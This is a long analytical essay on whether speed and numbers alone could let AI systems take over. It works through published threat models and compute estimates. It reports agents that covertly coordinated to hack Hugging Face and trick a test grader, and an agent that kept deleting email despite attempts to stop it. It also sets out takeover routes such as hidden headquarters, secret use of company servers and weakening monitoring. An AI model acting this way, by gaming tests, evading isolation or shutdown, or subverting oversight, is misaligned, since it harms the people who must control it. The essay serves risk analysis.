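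DragonGod and the commenter who defended the ant comparison agree that there is no higher kind of mind, but they disagree widely about how powerful a superintelligence would be. Universality cannot settle how powerful it would be, and DragonGod's low estimate seems to depend more on a separate suspicion that scale brings limited returns.

### The argument in premises

The reply that the distinction is a distraction is short enough to set out in full:

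1. What makes an AI dangerous, as far as takeover is concerned, is its ability to bring one about.
2. An ability consists in what its holder can achieve, whatever the method.
3. So if two AI systems can both carry out a takeover, they are both dangerous, even if one relies on better thinking and the other on speed and numbers.
4. Therefore, once an AI has passed the capability threshold, it does not matter whether its advantage is one of kind or of degree.

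Premise 1 leaves out motive and opportunity, but they can be held equal for the comparison. Premise 2 matches ordinary usage, in which a crane and a gang of labourers are both able to get a piano to the third floor. Step 3 is slightly complicated because two systems that pass the threshold can pass it by different margins. One might win only if everything went to plan, while the other would win even after people had improved their defences. But this is a difference in amount of ability, and an advantage in kind or in degree could produce it.

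The argument is valid, but it applies only to an AI that has already passed the threshold. It does not show that a difference in degree would be enough to get an AI there. The distinction can therefore still matter as evidence of whether an AI will pass the threshold. Similarly, a bridge that collapses under 40 tonnes will collapse whatever the lorry on it carries, but an engineer who learns that the cargo is feathers has good reason to expect the lorry to weigh less than that.

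"It does not matter" could mean that the distinction makes no difference to how bad a takeover would be, or that it makes no difference to how likely one is. The argument supports only the first. The commenter was careful to discuss only what follows if an AI does become powerful enough to destroy us. A reader who forgets the "if" may think the commenter has shown that speed and numbers are enough to make an AI that powerful.

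### The distinction as evidence

Some invented numbers show how the distinction can affect the probability of a takeover without affecting the harm. Suppose a future AI has a 90 per cent chance of takeover capability if its advantage is one of kind, and a 50 per cent chance if its advantage is only one of degree. Someone who thinks the two sorts of advantage equally likely should put the overall chance of takeover capability at

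0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%.

If that person then learns that the advantage is only one of degree, the chance that the AI is able to take over falls from 70 to 50 per cent. Suppose also that a takeover would kill all 8 billion people, and that an AI able to take over has a 10 per cent chance of having the motive and the opportunity. The expected number of deaths then falls from 560 million to 400 million, although a takeover would be just as bad.

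The reply applies when people already know that the AI could take over. Learning how it gained that ability would then not change their estimate of the danger. But they have to decide what to build, and how closely to guard it, before they know whether it could take over.

How much they should change their estimate depends on the gap between the two conditional chances. The figures in this table are also invented, and each row again assumes that the two sorts of advantage start out equally likely.

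| View of a difference in degree | Chance of takeover capability given a difference in kind | Chance given only a difference in degree | Chance before learning which | Fall on learning "only degree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always enough | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 2.5 points |
| Enough about half the time | 90% | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Rarely enough | 90% | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

The distinction hardly matters for someone who holds the view in the top row, as the commenter who defended the ant comparison may. DragonGod gave no figures, but expects superintelligences to be much weaker than most people expect, and so is probably nearer to the bottom row. The two could argue for a long time about whether a higher kind of mind is possible without discussing what they actually disagree about, which is how likely a difference in degree is to be enough to make an AI dangerous.

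The calculation also assumes that people can tell which sort of advantage an AI has before they see its effects. One commenter told DragonGod that the line is not at all clear in advance. Now that humans dominate the planet, it is easy to say that human language is different in kind from anything apes have, but much harder to say which of its features would have led anyone to predict this beforehand. If people call an advantage qualitative only after it has had large effects, they learn nothing new from the label. They would need a test they could apply earlier, such as Ngo's comparison with *n* people who work on a task for time *t*.

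They might also get the answer wrong. Another commenter asked which part of DragonGod's argument a chimpanzee could not have made while looking at an ant, shortly before humans arrived. The question gives people a reason to be less sure of their own judgement that no higher kind of mind exists, though it isn't evidence that one does. Suppose, using the earlier figures of 90 and 50 per cent, that experts who judge which sort of advantage an AI has are right 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true. When they report that the advantage is only one of degree, the chance of takeover capability should fall to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, instead of 50 per cent.

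### Definitions based on what a system can do

Several writers on AI risk avoid the question of kind and degree by defining the dangerous system by what it can achieve. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith says that an AI has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war and politics. The AI may consist of many smaller systems if together they can do almost all of the work in these tasks without people. The hundred million copied experts could therefore qualify by doing research faster than the best human scientists, and the single strategist by making better plans than the best human strategists.

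Carlsmith deliberately sets this standard low. It does not require superintelligence, or even human-level ability at everything, and he accepts that some of the systems it covers might not be very threatening, even together. In a footnote, he says he has not yet heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that there is one. In 2021 he thought there was about a 65 per cent chance that, by 2070, it would be feasible to build systems that have advanced capabilities, can plan, and understand what power would do for them. He put the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by then at only about 5 per cent, which he later raised to more than 10 per cent. Much else would have to happen before a catastrophe, including a contest with humans that the systems might lose.

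*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument with an even lower standard. It requires only that some AI systems can perform many important tasks "at or above human level". A system could meet this standard without beating the best human at anything.

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, argues that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he describes the usual argument, which is that an AI could become superintelligent and that a superintelligence could take over the world. He replies that an AI with only the abilities needed for a takeover would be just as much of a concern, even though it might be poor at most things and so would not count as a superintelligence. He calls these abilities "crucial capabilities"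 and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. His book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds that they could emerge at any stage from narrow AI, which does one sort of task, to full superintelligence.

Crucial capabilities also make the capability threshold more complicated than a point on a single scale. An AI might make up for mediocre hacking with very good persuasion, or the other way round, and Sotala thinks many combinations of abilities could be as dangerous as superintelligence, including some that nobody has thought of yet. This may be why Carlsmith could not find one level of ability that was both necessary and sufficient.

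Sotala separates the size of an AI's advantage from its source. He borrows Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* for technological and other advantages great enough to let an AI dominate the world completely. He adds *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning one that might seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill 10 million people or more. The possible sources include a rapid gain in speed, a rapid gain in intelligence, the combined growth of many systems, a few crucial capabilities, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Any of these sources could in principle give an AI either size of advantage.

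| Term | What the AI must be able to do | Would that be enough for a takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| High capability, in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* | Match or beat people at many important tasks | Not by itself |
| Advanced capabilities, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | Beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power | Not by itself |
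| Major strategic advantage, in Sotala | Put human society at risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people | Not necessarily |
| Decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom | Dominate the world completely | Yes |

None of these definitions refers to how the AI thinks. A writer who uses one of them can argue that AI is dangerous without taking a position on universality, and showing that there is no higher kind of mind would not be enough to refute the argument. But the writer still has to give a reason to expect real systems to meet the definition, and the question of whether their advantage is in kind or only in degree may well come up again there.

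Sotala's concept of a major strategic advantage covers a case that the reply leaves out. An AI that is too weak to take over may still try. If several AI systems have different aims, each has a reason to act before a stronger rival does, even with a poor chance of success. Sotala describes a scenario in which many such systems attack and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Hundreds of millions could die without any AI passing the threshold for takeover. An advantage in degree might therefore be enough to cause a catastrophe even if it is too small for a takeover.

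### How defences move the threshold

The ability an AI would need for a takeover depends on its opponents. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an EA Forum entry, points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because it may require safety from every present and future attack. An AI that killed everyone and destroyed itself in the process would not dominate anything, but humanity would still have permanently lost control of its future.

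Sotala applies the same reasoning to biological weapons, where the skill an AI would need to pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself. In some circumstances, an AI could cause a catastrophe without being better than humans in kind or in degree. Someone authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence, and so could an AI that people put in that position.

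The threshold can also fall while the AI stays the same. In another of Sotala's scenarios, companies, governments and individuals hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are good at them and make money. An AI might officially only advise a company, but if its advice had never been wrong, employees might be afraid to go against it, and the AI would then run the company in practice. Such an AI has less to overcome than one that starts with nothing and has to hide.

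Defences may improve as well. Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the success of an AI's attempt to seize power depends on both its ability and the strength of the opposition. He expects a world with very capable AI to be much better than the world of 2021 at detecting and resisting dangerous AI behaviour, partly because defenders would have their own AI systems. An AI that easily beat the best individual workers would not necessarily beat the best human organisations equipped with the best technology and trustworthy AI. He also warns against treating "better than human" as "arbitrarily capable".

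The usefulness of knowing whether an AI is better than humans in kind or only in degree depends on how strong the defences are. To use invented figures again, the copied experts and the strategist might each have a 95 per cent chance of success against almost no defences, and a 5 per cent chance against nearly perfect ones. In both cases, knowing which of them people were facing would be useless. It would be most useful if the defences could stop one but not the other. So the reply that the distinction does not matter is most convincing to people who think humanity would defend itself very badly.

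### Kendiukhov's case for expecting careless defenders

In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), Ihor Kendiukhov argues that humanity might defend itself very badly, and that the best-known stories about AI takeover overstate human competence. These stories are mostly written to persuade readers who doubt that an AI could beat competent humans, so they make the AI extremely capable. Kendiukhov would like more attention to whether a moderately intelligent AI could do catastrophic harm to a civilisation that is bad at dealing with new technological threats.

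He supports this low opinion of human defences with incidents from AI companies. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the sign of a model's training reward. Human raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The staff were asleep and noticed only after the training run had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment, the field of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, connected an AI agent to her email. It began deleting messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer and halted it by hand. In another incident at Meta, an AI agent posted an answer without approval, and an employee who followed its bad advice temporarily exposed sensitive data to colleagues not permitted to see it.

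Kendiukhov imagines AI systems that are slightly better than people in the relevant fields. They can do original scientific work, but they cannot rapidly improve themselves or outwit everybody. In his main example, they develop an extremely dangerous virus with human sympathisers. The work is slow and needs many experiments, and some of it appears in public blog posts. The people who are alarmed cannot stop it, and those who could are busy, believe that the danger is exaggerated, or are helping. He also imagines a government that orders a company to switch off its safety measures, and companies that decline to use an alignment technique because it would raise their costs by 2 per cent.

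If Kendiukhov is right, a small difference in degree could be enough for a catastrophe. The incidents he cites are good evidence that people at leading companies make elementary mistakes with AI and give it access they later regret, but they are much weaker evidence about how people would respond to a deliberate attack. Nobody at Meta thought humanity's survival depended on those emails, and people who are careless about a minor risk may be much more careful about a virus that has begun to kill them, though by then it might be too late to contain it.

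A commenter on the post objected that human extinction would be much less likely without superintelligence or AI that improves itself. AI research depends on many things working properly, so a badly run world might suffer a disaster that shut down the chip factories or the laboratories but left many people alive. The commenter imagined AI programs that were good at hacking and fraud but poor at writing secure code. They would fill the internet with scams and viruses until it was almost unusable, people would go back to paper and ink, and factories would mostly stop making chips.

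The need for a takeover to be permanent is a serious objection to the idea that human incompetence could make up for whatever an AI lacked. The AI systems would need electricity, chips and repairs for as long as any survivors could resist. If they depended on people for these, the human incompetence that let them start a disaster might also leave them unable to survive it. Careless defenders probably lower the ability an AI needs to cause a catastrophe more than the ability it needs to take over.

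A catastrophe short of takeover would also change the defences the next AI faced. Another commenter hoped for a near miss with severe damage, because it would make organisations much more careful. Sotala describes how a catastrophe could instead strain institutions and make it harder to coordinate and plan far ahead, which could contribute to a later AI project going even more wrong. Greater caution seems more likely if the damage is frightening but leaves governments and laboratories able to act on what they have learned.

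## Takeover by speed and numbers alone

Karnofsky made the best-known case that a difference in degree would be enough in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. Other writers had concentrated on AI systems with what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers, abilities far beyond any person's. Karnofsky thinks people would be in serious trouble without them. He sets aside why AIs would attack and asks only whether they would win. His argument has roughly six steps:

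1. Someone builds a human-level AI, around 2036 in his example, that is not fundamentally more intelligent than people.
2. Training the AI takes far more computing power than running it, so its makers can use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies.
3. The copies earn money, which pays for more hardware, and they find ways to run more copies on each machine. Their population may reach billions.
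4. The copies act together against people.
5. They get hold of computers that people cannot switch off.
6. From there they build up enough weapons, robots or control over other people's machines to overpower everyone else.

Only the first three steps are about numbers. Karnofsky asks his readers to suppose step 4 and doesn't argue for it. He also sets "human-level" rather high, since each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader. The average copy would then be much more able than the average person, though no more able than some people already are.

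### The arithmetic of copies

Karnofsky bases his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors". He assumes that training the AI takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run it for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 317 million years of work, which he rounds to 300 million. If training took a year, the same machines could then run about 300 million copies at once for another year. If training took only 100 days, the machines would have to be more powerful and could run more than a billion copies for the next 100 days.

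Three hundred million copies would be over a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. These comparisons understate how much work the copies could do, because they do not sleep. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year and a copy could work nearly 8,800, so together the copies could do the work of about 1.3 billion employees.

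Karnofsky assumed that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate without changing the training compute would reduce the population to about 30 million. He says that using central assumptions throughout would give a larger total than his, presumably because training would also take more compute.

The result depends on an AI needing far more computing power to train than to run. Karnofsky compares this with Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs a user very little to run. The gap exists because an AI learns slowly. In training it works through far more material than a person meets in a lifetime, whereas a finished copy does only the calculations its current task requires. If an AI could instead learn a profession from 20 years of experience, as people do, and a second of learning took as much computing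 power as a second of work, the computing power used in training would run only 20 copies for a year. The makers might still run millions, but only if they had a lot of other hardware, so it is safer to count the hardware directly.

### Counting the workers that existing chips could run

Nobody yet has hardware on the scale Karnofsky imagined. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that the machines OpenAI used to run its models could do about 10^25 operations a day. At that rate, a training run of 10^30 operations would take about 270 years. If a human-level AI needed 10^14 operations a second, the same machines could run about 1.2 million copies of it, less than half a per cent of Karnofsky's figure.

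Denain and colleagues themselves used a different method, based on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. They put the output of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at about 19 trillion tokens a day. They then needed to know how many tokens equal a human day's work, and tried two answers:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By this measure OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers.
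- On software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which makes 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. By this measure OpenAI could run between 2.4 and 24 million.

Combining the two gave a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The figure applies only to tasks that the AI could already do, so these are not 7 million human-level AIs. OpenAI's computing power has grown since the 2025 estimate, which assumed the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the total at about 1.7 million, which would raise the median to about 11 million if nothing else had changed.

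Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a second the world's Blackwell chips could produce running Kimi K2.6, a capable open model. Blackwell is a recent generation of Nvidia chips that made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate depends heavily on how much text the model has to keep in its context while it works. The last two columns of the table divide a day's output by the two ends of GPT-5's token range for an eight-hour day, so their accuracy depends on Kimi needing a similar number of tokens.

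| Text in view for each 1,000 tokens written | Output per second | Workers, at 8 million tokens a day | Workers, at 800,000 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 216 million | 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 65 million | 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 5 million | 54 million |

Planning a takeover would presumably be long and complicated work, so the bottom row seems the most relevant. It falls short of Karnofsky's 300 million by a factor of 6 to 60. But Epoch AI expects capacity for a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year from chips alone, or about tenfold in two years.

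Better software would add to that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies a 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power for running models by a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of given ability, and concludes that the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, 7 million workers would become 300 million in about 14 months. Developers could instead run fewer but smarter models, which would often achieve more, according to the paper. In practice, companies have tended to use models close to the best available. An AI population is therefore unlikely to grow to hundreds of millions without its members getting smarter, though the case is useful for testing the argument.

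So Karnofsky's number looks too high for the hardware of 2026 but quite possible within a few years. Having enough hardware wouldn't by itself make the workers human-level. It also wouldn't put them all in one place, because many companies own the world's chips and run different models on them.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has a more capable population in mind. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His description combines three advantages:

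- **Numbers.** The resources used to train the model can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together.
- **Speed.** Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world may respond too slowly for it to use all of this.
- **Quality.** Each copy is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.

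Amodei asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million geniuses appears, able to take ten mental actions for every one of ours. He thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. But he denies that this choice is inevitable, and he thinks humanity's odds are good if people act carefully.

Amodei's geniuses combine superior ability, speed and numbers, and removing some of these advantages helps show which ones make them dangerous. A single genius working at human speed would not alarm a security adviser, because the world has many Nobel Prize winners and none of them could conquer it. Millions of fast but ordinary professionals would still be alarming, and they are more or less what Karnofsky describes. Most of the threat therefore seems to come from numbers and speed. Even being better than any Nobel Prize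 winner could be only a difference in degree, since a large enough team with enough time might match the work. But Amodei sets no upper limit on how much better the geniuses are, so readers who find his country frightening may be imagining something cleverer than his argument requires.

The same computing power can run many copies of an AI or fewer copies at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed. The two arrangements may not be equally useful, because some work doesn't divide well among many copies.

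### Whether the copies would act together

The argument depends on step 4, because a hundred million experts who disagree with one another would not necessarily act together. Karnofsky says in a footnote that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other, which explains how they would communicate but not why they would want the same thing.

Copies of one model have had the same training, so they probably all have the same kind of aim. But if each copy wants *its own* task to succeed, they can still conflict over limited resources. Copies doing different jobs may also develop different aims if they keep learning. On the other hand, each copy would have a very good idea of how the others think, which might make their promises easier to trust than human ones.

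An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a cybersecurity test and meant them to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

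Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the program that marked the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked. One agent passed its notes to a second that had the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the second gave out hundreds of assignments. Agents specialised and developed rules for sharing equipment. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was accelerating quickly joined the attack. They reached some goals that Wijk and colleagues believe no single agent of similar ability would have reached, even with a very long time.

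Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, which is evidence against the idea that copies would look after only themselves. They often gave up little, because the agents that recruited them looked for ones with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single research model. A researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had in some cases included working with other agents, so OpenAI may have taught them some of this cooperation.

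The agents did not always coordinate well. Some of their efforts broke down into conflict, and they had trouble with messages from impostors. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, only 9 had received work that traced back to the main coordinator, although Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes "a sprawling hierarchy". The agents also shared the mistaken belief that the marking program would read the records of how they had reached their answers. Hundreds of copies working together never found out that they could have got full marks early on.

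Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. They warn that the agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attack was. According to the version of the report on LessWrong, one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A reader there complained about the restrictive terms on which OpenAI had admitted the investigators.

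The incident makes step 4 more believable than it was in 2022, because separate copies, without being told to cooperate, found each other and worked together on something they knew was off limits. The incident is much weaker evidence about takeover. The agents were all trying to pass the same test, and one agent's success took nothing away from the others, whereas AIs that seized the world would have to decide what to do with it. Seven hundred agents used considerable hacking skill as well as numbers to break into one company, and they gained no lasting control over anything.

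### Switching off the servers

The attack on Hugging Face lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. The next day Hugging Face locked out the rest. Some noticed that their stolen access no longer worked and decided to wait for it to come back.

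These agents had not prepared for a shutdown, but Karnofsky expects that AIs seeking power would. In his main scenario, people have put hundreds of millions of AIs to work throughout the economy. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity, much as a discontented population avoids hopeless revolts until it can rise all at once. There might be warning signs, but civil wars can begin quickly even when there are warning signs. Meanwhile, the AIs establish one or more headquarters where nobody can switch them off. They could persuade or pay people to rent property and servers for them, or use threats to make them do it. They could also secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work, or make a deal with a government.

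Karnofsky thinks a huge population of AIs could run on a fairly modest property, but this was not true on the hardware of 2025. By the earlier calculation, a million copies at 10^14 operations a second would have needed about 415,000 H100 chips, nearly as many as OpenAI then used to run all its models. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 290 megawatts, enough for somebody to notice. But if running costs fall tenfold a year, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates, the same million copies would need about 4,150 chips after two years and 415 after three, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building. The shutdown objection is therefore strong for the first human-level AIs, if they are expensive to run, and weakens as running costs fall.

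Running only a few AIs might not be safe. If people restricted human-level AI to a small part of the world's computers, the rest would be what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that broke into enough servers to copy itself could earn money, rent more machines through human helpers, and look to outsiders like an investment firm. Its hacking skill and the number of idle chips would then matter more than how many AIs there were at the start.

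Cotra, who was one of the three investigators and whose estimates Karnofsky had used, has described how AIs could avoid shutdown without leaving the company that made them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she gives her personal view that, compared with the cheating by AI agents known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. The hidden agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit each new model as it arrived. As the company handed over more of its work, they could come to control how it built future AI. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems.

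Cotra's "50%" is not a probability but her impression of how far the agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceit, and she gives no way to measure the remaining distance. A commenter asked what the mechanism would be, listed possibilities from advanced nanotechnology to nuclear threats, and doubted that most of them would be available within six months. Another replied that only the first step, the hidden operation, was supposed to happen that soon. The later steps in her account need more capable models and a lot of trust from people, so a large number of present-day agents could not carry them out by themselves.

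### Acting without bodies

Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous even without bodies. He says we ought to worry if a population of highly skilled humans as large as ours were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet from another planet. They could recruit allies, earn money, and operate robots and military equipment remotely. Amodei adds that AIs could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, and that people already do a good deal of work for someone they have never met.

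This is a good answer to anyone who thinks software cannot affect the physical world. But the comparison overstates the AIs' advantage in one respect, because they run on our computers, while the people on the other planet are out of our reach. The AIs would still need electricity, chips and repairs. Unless there were already enough robots to provide these, the AIs would have to keep many people cooperating or else wait for more robots, and waiting would give people more time to notice.

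### AIs on the human side

If many companies and governments have AI, some of it might defend people. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if AIs in general had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate against us, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs compared with humans. The reply is correct if step 4 holds for nearly all AIs. If instead a tenth of 300 million copies turned on people and the rest stayed loyal, the 30 million rebels would face humanity and 270 million AIs of equal ability. The argument from numbers would then favour the defenders, by nine to one counting only the AIs.

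So it matters a great deal whether AIs would go wrong together or separately. Amodei gives two reasons to expect them to go wrong together. AI companies use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and training is so expensive that nearly all systems may derive from a very small number of base models. Suppose ten models each had a 10 per cent chance of turning against people. If the chances were independent, all ten would turn only once in ten billion cases, but if the models shared the faults of one original, all ten would turn in 10 per cent of cases. Competition between countries might not provide much variety, since a state in a hurry to catch up could copy the leader's model along with its faults.

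Amodei also points out that a small number of hostile AIs might do great damage with weapons that are easier to use than to defend against, and biology is the area that worries him most. He is probably right that a small number could do this. But they would succeed because of the weapon, so it would not matter much whether there were hundreds of millions of them.

### Finding work for a hundred million experts

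A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would not know what to do with them. A thousand robot miners are fairly easy to organise, but a thousand investment bankers need a hierarchy, job descriptions and someone to make sure they don't pitch the same deal to the same client. Step 3 requires the copies to turn their work into money and power quickly, but a new product may need prototypes, trials, official approval and customers, and a new drug commonly takes ten years or more. The first company with human-level AI might have only six months to two years before its rivals caught up.

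One reply is that AIs could manage other AIs. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident set up a rough division of labour within days, although that is far fewer than 300 million. Another is that some research divides easily into separate projects. Businesses will also have had years of practice with weaker systems by the time human-level AI arrives. These replies make it likely that a company could find some use for a very large AI workforce, but they don't show that the last hundred million copies would add much to the first million.

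Someone who doubts that there would be hundreds of millions of AIs can still accept Karnofsky's conclusion. If human-level AI looked decisive for national power, governments would probably pay for it, use it for weapons, surveillance and the control of territory, and want to protect it from rivals. A state might therefore build a fortified site with its own power supply, staff it with people used to keeping secrets, and fill it with AIs. That site would be very close to the headquarters in step 5, and the AIs would not have needed to deceive anyone to get it.

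A much smaller population of AIs might be enough for a takeover in those circumstances, because people would themselves have lowered the level of capability needed. But the AIs would then succeed partly because of their position, not through speed and numbers alone.

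## How far speed and numbers can replace better thinking

A thousand copies of an expert and one copy running a thousand times faster do the same amount of thinking in a day, but they cannot always do the same work. The thousand copies have to divide the task, and some tasks are hard to divide. The fast copy can do the steps in order. A better thinker might find a method that needs fewer steps. Whether Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies could replace a cleverer mind therefore depends on the task.

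### Steps that have to come in order

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra workers can achieve. If a fraction *s* of a task has to happen in sequence, and *N* workers divide the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

If a tenth of a task has to happen in sequence and the rest can be divided among copies of an AI, a thousand copies finish it 1/(0.1 + 0.9/1,000) = 9.9 times faster than one. No number of copies can make it more than 10 times faster. A single mind that thinks 50 times faster finishes the whole task 50 times faster, because it also speeds up the sequential part.

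The plan in the table takes one expert 100 days, including 10 days for a chain of reasoning that nobody can split. The last column adds a five-day wait for a delivery.

| Who does the work | Thinking only | With the five-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 100 days | 105 days |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 10.1 days | 15.1 days |
| One copy at 50 times human speed | 2 days | 7 days |
| 1,000 copies at 50 times human speed | 5 hours | 5.2 days |

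Speed also has a limit when the task includes waiting for a delivery. Nothing in the table gets the plan done in under five days, and only someone who saw how to manage without the delivery could finish sooner.

Amdahl's law overstates how much large groups can speed up work, because it ignores the time they spend communicating. But it also assumes that everyone works on the same task. A hundred million copies of an AI could instead work on 100,000 plans at once, with a thousand copies on each. No single plan would be ready sooner, but defenders would have to deal with far more of them.

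Experiments with teams of AI agents show a similar pattern. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, December 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, in 180 combinations of model, team and task. On financial analysis, which can be split into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than one agent. On a task that required planning steps in order, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Each team shared a budget comparable to the single agent's, so the experiment measured the effect of dividing up a fixed amount of computation. A team might do better if each member brought its own computers, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done.

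Thinking ahead can get around some of the limit. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee can try to stop the thief as quickly as a person would act to protect his own gum, because the company did its thinking beforehand, when it hired and instructed its staff. A large population of AIs could likewise work out in parallel how to respond to thousands of things defenders might do, then look up the answer when one of them happened. They would still have to reason in sequence about any move they had not foreseen.

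### Waiting for experiments

Some of the steps that must happen in order involve waiting for a process other than thinking to finish. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider whether AIs that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. One obstacle they list is training new models, which can take three months or more. They know of no direct evidence on how much such waits would slow research. Developers could repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one, or find methods that need less training, but it is unclear how much this would help.

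*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that drug trials and other slow experiments would hold some fields back, but expects a large amount of AI thinking to make up for much of the delay. AIs could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the few experiments they did run. The paper also points out that the slowest fields do not set the average pace of progress, since mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly even if medicine made no progress.

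The point about averages holds for progress as a whole but not for a takeover, which needs particular things to be in place. A plan takes at least as long as its slowest necessary step. But an AI could choose among plans, and would prefer one without a slow step if one existed. Extra thinking helps it search for such a plan even when thinking cannot shorten any given experiment.

A shortage of equipment can have the same effect as a wait. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models research effort as a combination of thinking and computing power for experiments. The benefit of more thinking depends on how well it can replace computing power. Suppose that the two have equal weights, that researchers start with one unit of each, and that the amount of thinking then grows a millionfold while computing power stays the same. Research effort grows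 a thousandfold if the two are fairly good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 1), but doesn't quite double if they are poor ones (an elasticity of one half).

Nobody knows which case better describes AI research. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and more research might improve those predictions. A researcher with better judgement would need fewer and smaller experiments, which is one way better thinking can achieve what a million ordinary researchers with the same computers cannot.

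### Returns to more researchers

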